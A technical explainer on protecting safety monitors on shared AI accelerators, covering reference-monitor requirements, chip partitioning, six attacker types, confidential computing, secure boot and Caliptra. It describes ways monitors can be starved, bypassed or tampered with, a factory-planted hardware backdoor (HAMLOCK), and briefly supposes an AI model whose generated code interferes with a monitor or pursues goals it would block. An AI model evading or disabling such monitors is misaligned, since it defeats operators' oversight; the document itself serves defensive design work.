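# Hardware-enforced isolation of safety monitors on shared AI accelerators

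## Shared AI chips and what a safety monitor on them must do

A safety monitor is a component that observes a computation on an AI chip and can report, restrict or stop it. With hardware-enforced isolation, the chip's circuits, and not software alone, prevent the programs being observed from accessing the monitor. This isolation matters most on chips that several customers, or tenants, program at once. The tenants' code runs on the same silicon as the monitor, and the operator of the machines (a cloud provider, for example) did not write that code and usually does not inspect it.

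Operators share chips because idle ones are expensive. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data centres run language models, reports that giving each service a whole chip often leaves computing capacity unused when the memory runs out, or the reverse. It also reports that when tenants share a chip, one tenant's prompts can leak to another, and tenants can spy on each other through side channels such as timing.

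### The parts of an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). An accelerator's compute cores do the arithmetic. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, groups its cores into streaming multiprocessors. Its Blackwell chip has 192 of them, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). The chip also has a small amount of fast memory beside the cores, made up of registers and caches. A large model does not fit there, so its weights (the learned numbers that define it) are stored in external memory. On data-centre chips, this is usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the main die.

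Data travels between cores and memory over the network-on-chip. Direct memory access (DMA) engines, which NVIDIA calls copy engines, move whole blocks of data without a processor handling each transfer. A management processor runs the vendor's firmware and manages the whole chip. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control cores on each GPU, according to Petrie and Aarne. Some of these cores form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the host and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers.

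The host is the ordinary server that holds the accelerator, and the driver is the host software that controls it. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes how a job starts in the simplest case, on a small chip with reprogrammable logic. The host makes 12 writes to the accelerator's registers, giving the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, then the matrix sizes and some control settings, and finally setting a start bit. The accelerator then runs whatever its registers hold. It cannot check whether the 12 values belong together or whether anyone approved the job. One pass of the small language model in El-Hadedy's tests takes 210 such jobs. Large GPUs instead fetch batches of commands from queues in memory, but the host's software still normally decides what runs.

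Tenants' code runs on the compute cores and, as an ordinary application, on the host. Tenants influence most of the other parts without running code on them.

| Part | Whose code runs on it | What a tenant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cores | The tenant's | Choose the instructions |
| On-chip memory | None | Fill it, and push other data out of shared caches |
| External memory | None | Read and write its own allocation |
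| Network-on-chip | None | Load it with traffic |
| DMA engines | None; they follow queued commands | Request copies |
| Management processor | The vendor's or operator's | Send it requests through the driver |
| Host driver | Usually the operator's | Call its functions |

The entry for the driver has an exception when an operator passes a whole GPU through to a tenant's virtual machine. The driver then runs inside that machine, where the tenant may well be the administrator, so a monitor can't rely on the driver being trustworthy.

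### Sharing by turns and by division

*SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of hardware-protected execution environments, distinguishes partitioning a resource in time from partitioning it in space. When a resource is partitioned in time, parties take turns using all of it. Security then depends on the switch, which has to save the outgoing party's data, clear it from the hardware and restore the incoming party's. When a resource is partitioned in space, each party has its own piece. Many real systems mix the two, for instance by occasionally changing how the resource is divided.

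On GPUs, sharing by turns is called time-slicing, in which workloads alternate in short slots on the same cores. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* says that these workloads use the same GPU memory without strict isolation. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* likewise warns that this method gives no memory or fault isolation between workloads. (Kubernetes is a widely used system that distributes programs over servers.) However, NVIDIA lists isolated address spaces for GPUs that are time-shared by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. This means that a program in one virtual machine cannot refer to memory locations that belong to another. The virtual machines still share the cores, and a program computes nothing while it waits for its turn.

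NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one GPU into at most seven instances (NVIDIA, 2025, *MIG User Guide*). Each instance has its own cores and its own path through the memory system: network ports, cache banks, memory controllers and the address lines to external memory. One tenant can therefore thrash its cache or saturate its memory without slowing the others. On the 40-gigabyte version of the A100, an older data-centre GPU, the smallest instance gets a seventh of the multiprocessors, an eighth of the memory and one copy engine. The division is rather coarse because instances come only in set sizes. Seven of the smallest use 35 of the 40 gigabytes and leave 5 idle.

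According to the guide, an operator can split an instance further into "compute instances", which have their own multiprocessors but share the parent's memory and engines, so two tenants placed in one parent lose much of the separation. Security also depends on who can change the division. By default, only an administrator of the host can create or destroy instances, but the administrator can delegate that right to ordinary users.

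NVIDIA designed MIG to give customers predictable speed and to keep one customer's faults from affecting another. Protecting a safety monitor is a different problem, because the monitor has to inspect the workloads running beside it.

### What counts as a safety monitor

The definition covers several kinds of monitor. One reads a model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, and searches them for signs of behaviour the operator wants to catch. Another checks which jobs may run. El-Hadedy's hardware gate, for example, passes a job to the accelerator only if a separate authority has approved it. A third detects corrupted computation. *BARE-AI* (2026) uses counters on the chip to detect when an attacker has flipped bits in a model's stored weights.

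The published designs serve purposes other than policing tenants. El-Hadedy's gate protects an embedded device from its own faulty or hostile software, and *BARE-AI* protects the owner's model from sabotage. The nearest support for monitoring activations comes indirectly from Petrie and Aarne, who propose a processor that would let AI developers prove to outsiders, such as the parties to a treaty, how they have used their chips. They list several things it might measure, including the contents of external memory, the instructions sent to the chip, network traffic, performance counters and power draw. A monitor of activations would need access to external memory or, because some activations never leave the chip, a tap inside the cores.

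### Anderson's three requirements

The standard for judging such a component comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. Anderson argued that the hard case was a malicious user who has legitimate access, can program the machine, and uses that ability against its controls. A tenant on a shared AI chip is in the same position, and the tenant's software could also misbehave without the tenant intending it. El-Hadedy cites a recent incident in which an autonomous AI agent gained access to production machine-learning systems, and concludes that software with valid credentials may still not behave as intended.

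Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a checking component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism that carries out the checks:

- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
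- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

The last of these is stricter than it sounds, because *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equates it with being provable.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register, a kind of reference monitor that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state that suspended the bounds check, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system were treated as the real checking mechanism, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.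 The system also failed the requirement to resist tampering, since several teams had already broken into it.

Anderson's mechanism allows or refuses each access before it happens, whereas a safety monitor may check only samples or raise an alarm afterwards. "Always invoked" therefore means different things for different monitors. For a monitor that approves jobs, it means that no job reaches the cores without going through the monitor, so El-Hadedy requires the gate to be the only bus path from the processor to the accelerator's registers. For a monitor that reads activations or looks for corruption, it means that the monitor gets the data and computing time it needs for every job it is meant to check, however busy the tenants keep the chip.

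Anderson also said the concept does not cover identifying users, guarding the building, protecting communications, or ensuring that the hardware works. He thought hardware faults had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents. That assumption is harder to defend for AI clusters, where Noor and colleagues describe silent data corruption (wrong results with no error signal) as unavoidable in operation.

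### A monitor that runs as an ordinary program

An operator could write the monitor as a normal GPU program that takes turns with a tenant's program on the same chip. This approach is cheap and needs no new hardware.

Whether a tenant can tamper with the monitor depends on what the tenant controls. If the two programs have separate address spaces, the tenant's code cannot directly overwrite the monitor's. But plain time-slicing provides no fault isolation, so a crash that the tenant provokes may also take down the monitor. Schneider and colleagues class an attacker who controls the host's operating system separately from ordinary software, because such an attacker controls memory and scheduling and so could pause the monitor, replace it or alter the data it reads. A monitor built into the tenant's own process, for instance as a library, has no protection because the tenant's code can overwrite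 any part of it.

This design fails outright on the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. The host can start a job without going through the monitor, so a tenant's job can begin and end between two of the monitor's turns. The separate address spaces that protect the monitor's memory from the tenant also prevent the monitor from reading the tenant's memory. A monitor that runs as an ordinary program can therefore examine only what the tenant hands over, and a dishonest tenant will hand over something harmless.

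The monitor itself might be a few hundred lines long, but its verdict is only as reliable as the driver, operating system and runtime libraries beneath it. These all belong to its trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. Anderson rejected GCOS III at 300,000 instructions, and a modern Linux system is many times larger. So the design fails here too, unless one is willing to trust all that software without verifying it.

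Giving the monitor its own MIG instance fixes some of this, because the tenant can no longer starve it of cores or memory bandwidth, or crash it by crashing itself. But NVIDIA's guide states that programs in different instances cannot use the usual means of sharing GPU memory, so the monitor still cannot read the tenant's data, and jobs still start without its involvement. A monitor needs a one-way barrier that keeps the tenant from reaching it but lets it read the tenant's work and, if it is to stop anything, hold up a job. Products that keep customers apart normally block access in both directions. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which hides a customer's data from the operator, currently also blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly.

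### An example chip

A hypothetical chip illustrates the problem. It has 16 clusters of 8 cores, 128 in all, and every cluster uses the same external memory.

| Party | Clusters | Cores | Share of cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant A | 8 | 64 | 50% |
| Tenant B | 7 | 56 | 43.75% |
| Safety monitor | 1 | 8 | 6.25% |

The monitor has 8 cores and the tenants have 120. If all cores are equally fast, the monitor can repeat at most one fifteenth of what the tenants compute, so it has to check samples or run something much lighter than the models it observes. That may be enough, since Petrie and Aarne suggest that a useful checking processor might redo the work of only one Blackwell multiprocessor, about 1/192 of the chip.

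A monitor with its own cluster does not wait for a turn on the cores, but this does not make it tamper-proof. Its code and data may be in external memory that the tenants also use, and tenants might be able to reach the settings that reserve the cluster. A dedicated cluster also does not ensure that the monitor is always invoked. If the host can start a job directly on tenant A's clusters, the monitor may detect the job late or never, and if tenant B floods the external memory with requests, the monitor's own reads queue behind them. If a DMA engine accepted any address from tenant A, A could also use it to overwrite the monitor's data without running any instructions on the monitor's cluster.

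## Who might tamper with the monitor, and with what access

On the example chip, tenant A can reach the monitor only through the parts they share. An employee of the operator with administrator access to the host has an easier way, because they can reset the chip or change its settings. Someone with physical possession of the chip can interfere with its circuits directly. A reserved cluster helps against tenant A but may do nothing against the other two.

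A threat model states who attacks, with what access and to what end, and which parts of the system the defender assumes to be sound. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open specification for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, meaning the hardware and first code that all other checks start from. It grades attackers by their tools (from debugging software to electron microscopes), by their expertise, and by whether they have physical or only remote access. The assumptions matter as much as the attacker, because a design that assumes an honest host administrator offers no protection against a dishonest one.

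### Six attackers

A *rival tenant* attacks the monitor that watches another customer. It runs its own code on its own cores, calls the driver's ordinary functions and has no administrator rights. It might want to sabotage the other customer's work unnoticed or set off false alarms. The defender assumes that the chip, its firmware and the operator's software are sound. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 designs for trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. It describes this attacker as an "evil task". The evil task shares an accelerator with its victim and spies on it, or reaches its data through altered page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory.

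An *evading tenant* attacks the monitor on its own jobs to run something forbidden. It has the same access as a rival tenant and also controls everything the monitor inspects: the model, the data, and the size and timing of the jobs. A tenant with a whole GPU passed through to it may also control the driver, and the defender can then trust only the chip, its firmware and the hypervisor. An evading tenant may not need to break anything if it can find a path that bypasses the monitor. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect that the power of large models will give some actors a strong incentive to evade controls built into chips.

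An *AI model* becomes an attacker when code it generates runs on the chip and interferes with the monitor. It has the access of the account that runs the code, usually a tenant's, so the defender makes the same assumptions as for a tenant. The model may have no hostile aim. If someone asks it to speed up a program, it might write code that unintentionally uses resources that the monitor needs. It might also pursue a goal that the monitor would block. In either case, the code may run before anyone has read it. Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, observe that AI agents may generate or select their program logic only at run time, in response to a language model's output, so nobody can audit it at deployment. They are concerned with leaks of confidential data, but the same fact weakens any scheme that relies on reviewing tenants' programs in advance. If the operator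 gives a model administrator credentials, the model has an insider's access.

An *insider* works for the operator, or has stolen the credentials of someone who does, and acts only through software. The insider controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and driver, and might want to switch off monitoring for one customer or falsify its reports. The defender assumes that the chip is sound and that the vendor's signing keys are safe. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker who controls the host can drop, replay or reorder tasks, end them early, write to the accelerator's control registers, or send work to an emulated device instead of the real chip. Most of these attacks would deprive a monitor of data or computing time as easily as they would harm a customer.

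An *owner* has physical possession of the chip, administrator rights over the machine and plenty of time. The owner wants to use the chip without the monitor reporting to an outside party, such as a regulator. The defender can assume only that the chip was designed and manufactured honestly. A cloud company that owns its chips is the operator to its tenants and the owner to a regulator. States can be owners too, so O'Gara and colleagues call for tamper protection that might have to withstand state-level attackers. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suspicion of subversion alone could undermine verification between states. They might then demand full visibility of each other's workloads or, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it. People disagree about whether anyone should be able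 to lock owners out of their own chips.

In this list, a *manufacturer* is anyone who can alter the circuits before the chip is sold. This could be a design house, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, or a foundry, the factory that makes the chip. A manufacturer may want to create a way around the monitor or corrupt results, so the defender cannot assume that the chip matches its published design. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a chip company that does its own final testing but relies on an untrustworthy foundry or supplier, which alters the arithmetic circuits to wear out early so that errors appear only after the chip has passed its tests.

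### Confidential computing guards against the operator

Most commercial hardware that isolates programs from a privileged attacker is confidential-computing hardware, which protects customers' data while a machine is processing it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version for CPUs, names the cloud operator, a compromised hypervisor and a privileged insider as the parties to keep out. In conventional virtualisation, the hypervisor can read and write all of a customer's memory, and only background checks, audits and similar measures restrain the people who control it. With SEV-SNP, the CPU encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor never holds, and it detects tampering. The hypervisor still controls when the customer's virtual machine runs.

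Confidential computing protects a tenant from the operator, but a safety monitor often has to protect the public, the operator or other tenants from the tenant it observes. If tenant A trains a model that its contract forbids, confidential computing would shield that training from both the operator's staff and the operator's monitor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the technology as a way to keep the compute provider from learning what runs on its machines unless the user chooses to share an attestation, a signed statement of what the chip has loaded. A tenant trying to evade the monitor has no reason to share one. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide*, firewalls on the GPU already block ordinary developer tools when confidential mode is on, including Nsight Systems, which programmers use to see where a program spends its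 time.

The two purposes also require trusting different parties. Confidential computing puts the customer's own software inside the protected area, often including the accelerator's driver. Wang and colleagues count 1.4 million lines of code in NVIDIA's open-source driver, which the customer's protected virtual machine must then contain. That virtual machine is a poor place for a monitor, because the customer administers it and the driver alone is far larger than the system Anderson rejected.

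The two purposes also differ in what counts as a successful attack. Halting a computation inconveniences a customer who cares about secrecy but leaks nothing, whereas halting a monitor while the workload keeps running is a complete failure for the operator who relies on it. Wang and colleagues found that most accelerator designs treat denial of service as a separate problem. One exception is AvaGPU, which schedules the main processor and the GPU jointly so that an attacker cannot delay a task indefinitely. A monitor needs either a similar guarantee or a rule that the tenant's cores stop whenever the monitor does. Under that rule, halting the monitor causes an outage but does not let the tenant run unobserved.

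The underlying circuits can still be useful. A tenant could agree to run the operator's monitor inside its protected area, and attestation could show the operator that the monitor is there. The software would then have to prevent the tenant from removing the monitor after the check, a requirement that doesn't arise when a customer is protecting its own data.

### Which protection answers which attacker

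Five kinds of protection recur in the literature. Fixed boot code is the first code a chip runs at power-on. It is stored where nobody can rewrite it, and it can check the signature of whatever loads next. Reserved cores run only the monitor. Access filters are circuits that check each request for memory or control registers against a list of what the requester may use. Attestation lets an outsider check which firmware the chip has loaded. Tamper-resistant packaging makes it harder to open the chip or probe its insides.

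In the table, "yes" means the protection blocks the attacker's main route to altering, starving or bypassing the monitor, assuming the protection works. "Partly" means it blocks one route and leaves another open. None of the five protections can detect forbidden work that a tenant has disguised, because that depends on how good the monitor is.

| Attacker | Fixed boot code | Reserved cores | Access filters | Attestation | Tamper-resistant packaging |
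|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival tenant | Partly: altered firmware fails the check at the next restart | Partly: the monitor keeps its computing time but still shares memory | Yes: they refuse requests for the monitor's memory | No: it covers loaded firmware, not a neighbour's later behaviour | No: the tenant never touches the chip |
| Evading tenant | Partly: the tenant cannot load a doctored monitor but may go round a genuine one | Partly: the tenant cannot occupy the monitor's cores but may bypass them | Yes: they can close every path to the compute cores except the monitored one | Partly: it shows that the monitor loaded, not that it sees every job | No: the tenant works remotely |
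| AI model | Partly: the chip rejects firmware that the model wrote but runs its ordinary jobs | Partly: generated code cannot use the monitor's cores but can flood shared links | Yes: they check each request, whoever or whatever wrote the code | No: it does not cover programs written after start-up | No: the model acts through software |
| Insider | Yes: administrator rights cannot change it | Partly: this fails if the host can redraw the division | Partly: this fails if the host can edit the list | Partly: it exposes replaced firmware if someone outside the operator checks | No: the insider acts through software |
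| Owner | Partly: physical interference may upset its checks | Partly: they withstand the owner's software but not physical interference | Partly: they do not cover tampering outside the chip | Partly: it fails if the owner extracts the signing key | Yes: it makes opening the chip slow and expensive |
| Manufacturer | No: the manufacturer puts it there | No: a hidden circuit can ignore the division | No: a hidden circuit can sit behind them | No: a valid signature does not rule out extra circuits | No: the alteration is already inside |

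Access filters provide most of the protection against tenants and AI models, but their value against an insider depends on who sets the rules. With NVIDIA's MIG, for example, an insider who administers the host could remove the partition reserved for the monitor. For accelerators that hold valuable model weights, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires the accelerator to be a security domain separate from the host, and requires the accelerator, not the host, to control that configuration. This requirement is meant to protect the weights, but a monitor that has to withstand an insider needs the same arrangement.

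Attestation helps against an insider only if the insider does not control the checking. *A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (2025) reports that most public cloud offerings of protected virtual machines still make customers rely on the provider for attestation, even though the provider is the party they are supposed not to trust. The signed attestation report can also be false. The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack called Mior, in which a malicious host alters the memory of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP and fakes the report of which software it runs. That attack concerns AMD's main processors. For accelerators, Wang and colleagues found no attestation at all on 34 of the 44 devices used in the designs they surveyed.

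Attackers can also cooperate. A tenant who bribes an insider controls both the workload and the host. Defending against this pair requires filters that the host cannot change and attestation that a party outside the operator checks.

### What published designs include and exclude

The survey by Wang and colleagues shows that the field has concentrated heavily on the operator as the attacker. It sorts attacks on accelerator computing into 16 kinds. One comes from another task on the same accelerator, five need physical access, and most of the rest start from the host's operating system or hypervisor. The target is always a customer's task or the environment it runs in. None of the 16 involves a customer hiding its own work from the operator or an alteration during manufacture.

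The designs also differ in where they put the controlling component. By the survey's count, 16 of the 51 put it in privileged software on the host's processor, 31 on the accelerator or on attached security hardware, and 4 split it between the two. The designs with control on the accelerator are the better starting point for a monitor that must withstand an insider, because hardware separates the controller from the host.

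Physical attackers get less attention. Wang and colleagues judge 30 of the 51 designs vulnerable because they send or store unencrypted data where an attacker could reach it. The overhead of encryption is one likely reason. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, coordinating encryption between the main processor and the accelerator lengthened the start-up phase by about 48 to 73% and text generation by 40 to 45%. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such overhead in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* and report a 12.3% speed-up over earlier protection schemes, also in simulation.

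In their threat model, everything on the chip is trusted and nothing outside it is. Other designs set the trust boundary elsewhere. The table below compares this model with Caliptra, *BARE-AI* and NVIDIA's confidential mode. NVIDIA's exclusions come from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of unofficial notes, so they are less authoritative than the others.

| Design | Purpose | Attackers included | Excluded |
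|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | Keep models and data secret and unaltered | Anyone who can read, change or replay data outside the chip | Inference from power use or electromagnetic signals; any access to the chip's interior |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | Keep customers' data from the operator | Host software, administrators, eavesdroppers on the link to the host | Denial of service; opening the package |
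| Caliptra | Prove which firmware a chip runs | Software attackers, and physical attackers who leave the package closed | Opening the package; integration at the foundry |
| *BARE-AI* | Detect sabotage of a model's weights | Attackers who corrupt stored weights through software or disturbance | Compromised trusted firmware; hidden circuits; probing inside the chip |

Of the four designs, Caliptra assumes the most powerful software attacker. For its most valuable secrets, it assumes the attacker already controls all the changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. If a monitor took its identity from such a root of trust, an attacker could take over the monitor's firmware without getting the secrets that reveal the change. But all four designs assume that nobody has reached the inside of the chip, either by opening it or by altering it at the factory.

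Buyers can't easily check that assumption. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult for outsiders to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how the parts fit together before they could test any of them.

### A chip altered at the factory

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack by someone at the design house or foundry who also has full access to the customer's model. That access is realistic if the customer sends the model to the manufacturer to be fitted to the chip. The paper covers custom chips that run image classifiers in small devices, and excludes GPUs. The attacker slightly changes the model and hides two tiny circuits in the chip. Both changes are needed to make the chip give the attacker's answer when an image contains a chosen mark,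 such as a small red square.

The attack worked every time on three standard image sets. On an unaltered chip, the same model misread fewer than 1% of the marked images, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. Two tools for detecting sabotaged models therefore found nothing. The hidden circuits took up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area.

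The claim that nobody could find the circuits has less support than these results. Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware tests. They argue that a tester would have to try too many inputs to trigger the circuits by chance, and that normal variation between chips would hide the extra area and power. This is plausible, but one of their three chip designs used up to a few percent more power, which might be easier to notice. They also acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed on deep-learning accelerators in the field, although they cite documented backdoors in other chips, including military-grade ones.

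*HAMLOCK* shows why most threat models exclude tampering during manufacture. Boot code, filters and signing keys are all circuits or data in the chip, so none of them can establish that the chip was built as designed. Caliptra does list malicious manufacture among the threats to a device's secret identity, and it stores the underlying value in scrambled form to counter it. This protects that secret but does not reveal an extra circuit elsewhere on the chip.

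The hidden circuits in *HAMLOCK* read a model's internal activations and change the output in response. A manufacturer might use similar circuits to suppress a monitor's alarm, though Amgain and colleagues did not test this. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security that he expects the triggering method to carry over to language models on custom accelerators, and that his group is working on such attacks. To defend against them, he recommended inspecting finished chips and tracking a model's internal behaviour while it runs. But if the same factory made the monitor, it could have altered that too. A buyer who distrusts the manufacturer would need a monitor from a different supplier, on a separate chip.

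## Boot code that cannot be changed

Fixed boot code is usually too small to serve as a safety monitor, but it can check the monitor before the chip runs it. How well this check protects the monitor depends on what "fixed" means. Words like "immutable" and "read-only" may refer to any of four protections, and each leaves different people able to change the monitor.

### Four kinds of protection

The factory prints the contents of mask ROM (read-only memory) into the circuit with the same stencils, called masks, that it uses for the rest of the chip. No software can rewrite this memory, whatever its privileges.

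One-time-programmable (OTP) memory starts with every bit at 0. A circuit on the chip can "burn" a bit, permanently setting it to 1, often by altering a tiny fuse. OTP memory suits values that differ from chip to chip, such as a secret identity, or that the designers don't know in advance.

Signed code is stored in rewritable memory, such as flash. The vendor signs the code with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who can write to the flash can replace the code, but the chip will not run a replacement without a valid signature.

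A write lock protects the running copy. Once the boot code sets the lock, the hardware blocks all writes to a region of memory until the next reset clears the lock.

| Protection | Who can still change the monitor | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | The manufacturer | Only in chips it has not yet made |
| OTP memory | Whoever controls the circuit that burns bits | At any time, but only by turning zeros into ones |
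| Signature check | Whoever holds the signing key | At any update |
| Write lock | Anyone who can get a new version past the boot code | After the next reset |

An attacker who controls the circuit that burns OTP memory can turn zeros into ones but not the reverse, which makes it very hard to replace the vendor's key with their own. Suppose the memory holds a hash of the vendor's public key. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. About 192 bits of a 384-bit hash are ones, and the attacker needs a key whose hash has ones in all the same places. For any given key, the chance of that is about 1 in 2^192. The attacker could easily ruin the hash, though, and the chip would then reject all firmware. For Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, CHIPS Alliance specifies a command that deliberately destroys a chip's secret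 identity by setting all of its bits to 1, for instance when a device is retired.

The four protections work best together. Mask ROM can hold the code that checks the monitor's signature, and OTP memory can hold the hash of the key used for that check. The monitor can then be stored in flash as signed code, with a write lock on the running copy.

### Starting the chip step by step

Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the next one before running it. On the example chip, with its 16 clusters of cores, it could work like this:

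1. *Reset.* The hardware stops all 16 clusters and starts only the management processor, at a fixed address in mask ROM.
2. *ROM code.* The processor clears its working memory and tests its cryptographic circuits on problems with known answers.
3. *Key hash.* The monitor's firmware comes with a public key. The ROM code computes the hash of that key and compares it with the hash in the fuses. If they differ, the chip stops.
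4. *Signature check.* The ROM code uses the key to check the signature on the firmware.
5. *Version check.* It compares the firmware's version number with the lowest version that the fuses allow.
6. *Load.* It copies the firmware into memory that only the monitor's cluster uses, and checks the hash of the copy. Checking only the original in flash would let someone who controls the flash swap the data between the check and the copying.
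7. *Write lock.* It locks that memory, along with the settings that reserve the cluster and control the access filters.
8. *Release.* The monitor starts and signals that it is ready. Only then does the hardware let the tenants' 15 clusters run.

The tenants' cores have to start last because the monitor is vulnerable until the ROM code has set the locks. If tenant A's cores were already running, A might overwrite the monitor after the signature check but before the lock, and the chip would then run A's version even though the original had passed the check. A might also change the access filters before the ROM code sets them, and so give itself access. Even a tenant that interfered with nothing could run jobs unobserved until the monitor was ready. The DMA engines must wait too, since a transfer left over from before the reset could still overwrite the monitor's memory.

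This order also means an insider who corrupts the flash can put the chip out of service but cannot run tenants' jobs without the monitor.

If the operator resets only the monitor's cluster, for instance to install an update, its lock opens while the tenants are still running, which reopens the gap. The chip must either stop the tenants as well or have a separate barrier that keeps them out of the monitor's memory while the lock is open.

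Secure boot also checks the monitor only at the start. The monitor reads data that tenants choose, and a bug in how it handles that data could let a tenant take control of it hours later. A write lock on the monitor's instructions limits the damage but doesn't cover data the monitor has to keep changing. The monitor's weights and alarm thresholds are data too, so they need to be in a locked region. Otherwise an attacker could raise the threshold without changing the program.

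NVIDIA's recent GPUs already boot in much the same way. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a security processor on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs boots from fixed ROM and establishes the chain of trust before any other firmware may run. A reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* on NVIDIA's developer forum gives the rough order for the H100, a Hopper GPU: an external security chip if the board has one, then the security processor, the GPU System Processor and finally a security microcontroller called SEC2. None of these is a safety monitor, but NVIDIA could in principle add one to the chain.

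Arm's *Safety Boot* describes a component closer to a monitor. Its "safety island" is a group of cores for safety-critical programs, of the kind that road-vehicle standards cover. A separate security engine loads the island's firmware into memory. The island then computes a checksum of that copy and halts if the result differs from the checksum that the builders appended to the firmware. This check catches random hardware faults during copying, as intended, but it would not stop an attacker, who could replace both the firmware and the checksum.

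The island also checks that certain control registers hold the expected values, and halts if they don't. A safety monitor could likewise check the access filters itself before the tenants start.

### Caliptra as a real design

Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established Caliptra in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025). CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation body for open hardware, hosts the project. A safety monitor could use Caliptra as a starting point, although the partners did not design it to watch what tenants do.

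The newest version listed in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* is 2.1. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced its hardware design in October 2025. Version 2.2 is in preparation, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists talks about it for an industry conference in mid-October 2026.

It is unclear how many chips contain Caliptra. In *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, Mains (2026), then the executive director of CHIPS Alliance, reports widespread adoption in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage. Microsoft (2025) lists Caliptra as part of Azure's security architecture, and Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, describes building it into its own product. All of these sources have an interest in the project's success. Neither Mains nor Bryankel names an AI accelerator that uses Caliptra.

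The ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance follows the order described above up to the write lock, with several refinements. The hash in the fuses covers a list of keys instead of a single key. The list can hold up to 4 elliptic-curve keys and, depending on the type, up to 4 or 32 keys for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Separate fuses cancel individual keys, so the vendor can retire a stolen key without scrapping the chip. The ROM code checks four signatures, one of each kind from the vendor and one of each kind from the device's owner.

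These signatures cover only a short header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hash of each piece of firmware. If someone changed one byte of firmware, its hash would no longer match the table. If they also changed the table, its hash would no longer match the header, and changing the header would invalidate the signatures. A few signature checks can therefore protect any amount of code.

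Once the firmware is in place, the ROM code locks the instruction memory and a set of recorded values. Some of these values, such as the hashes of the first piece of changeable firmware and of the owner's keys, stay locked until a cold reset, which restarts everything. Others, such as the firmware's version number, unlock at a warm reset, which keeps the contents of memory. When someone updates the firmware without a cold reset, the ROM code checks the whole new version but accepts it only if the first piece and the keys are the same as before.

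After a warm reset, the ROM code reuses the firmware already in memory without checking it again, and sets the locks again. This saves time but is safe only if nothing else can write to that memory before the locks are set. A chip designer who put a safety monitor in that memory would have to make sure that no tenant's core or DMA engine was active during that time.

Caliptra also lets anyone who holds a debug key unlock a finished chip by signing a random number that the chip supplies. Debug access often lets engineers read and change memory directly, so debug keys may need as much protection as signing keys. The ROM code includes the chip's debug state in its measurements, so attestation can reveal that someone unlocked the chip.

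The ROM's work ends when it hands control to the firmware. It has no step that keeps tenants' cores from running, so the designers of the surrounding chip would have to add one.

### What fits in the fuses

A chip needs very little storage to check even a large monitor. A 256-bit hash takes 32 bytes, however long the firmware is, and Caliptra's 384-bit hash takes 48 bytes.

The monitor itself is much bigger. One of the simplest designs is a linear probe, which multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. If a layer of the model has 8,192 activations and each weight takes 8 bits, the probe for that layer takes 8 KB. Probing every layer of an 80-layer model would take 640 KB, not counting the program that does the arithmetic.

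| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
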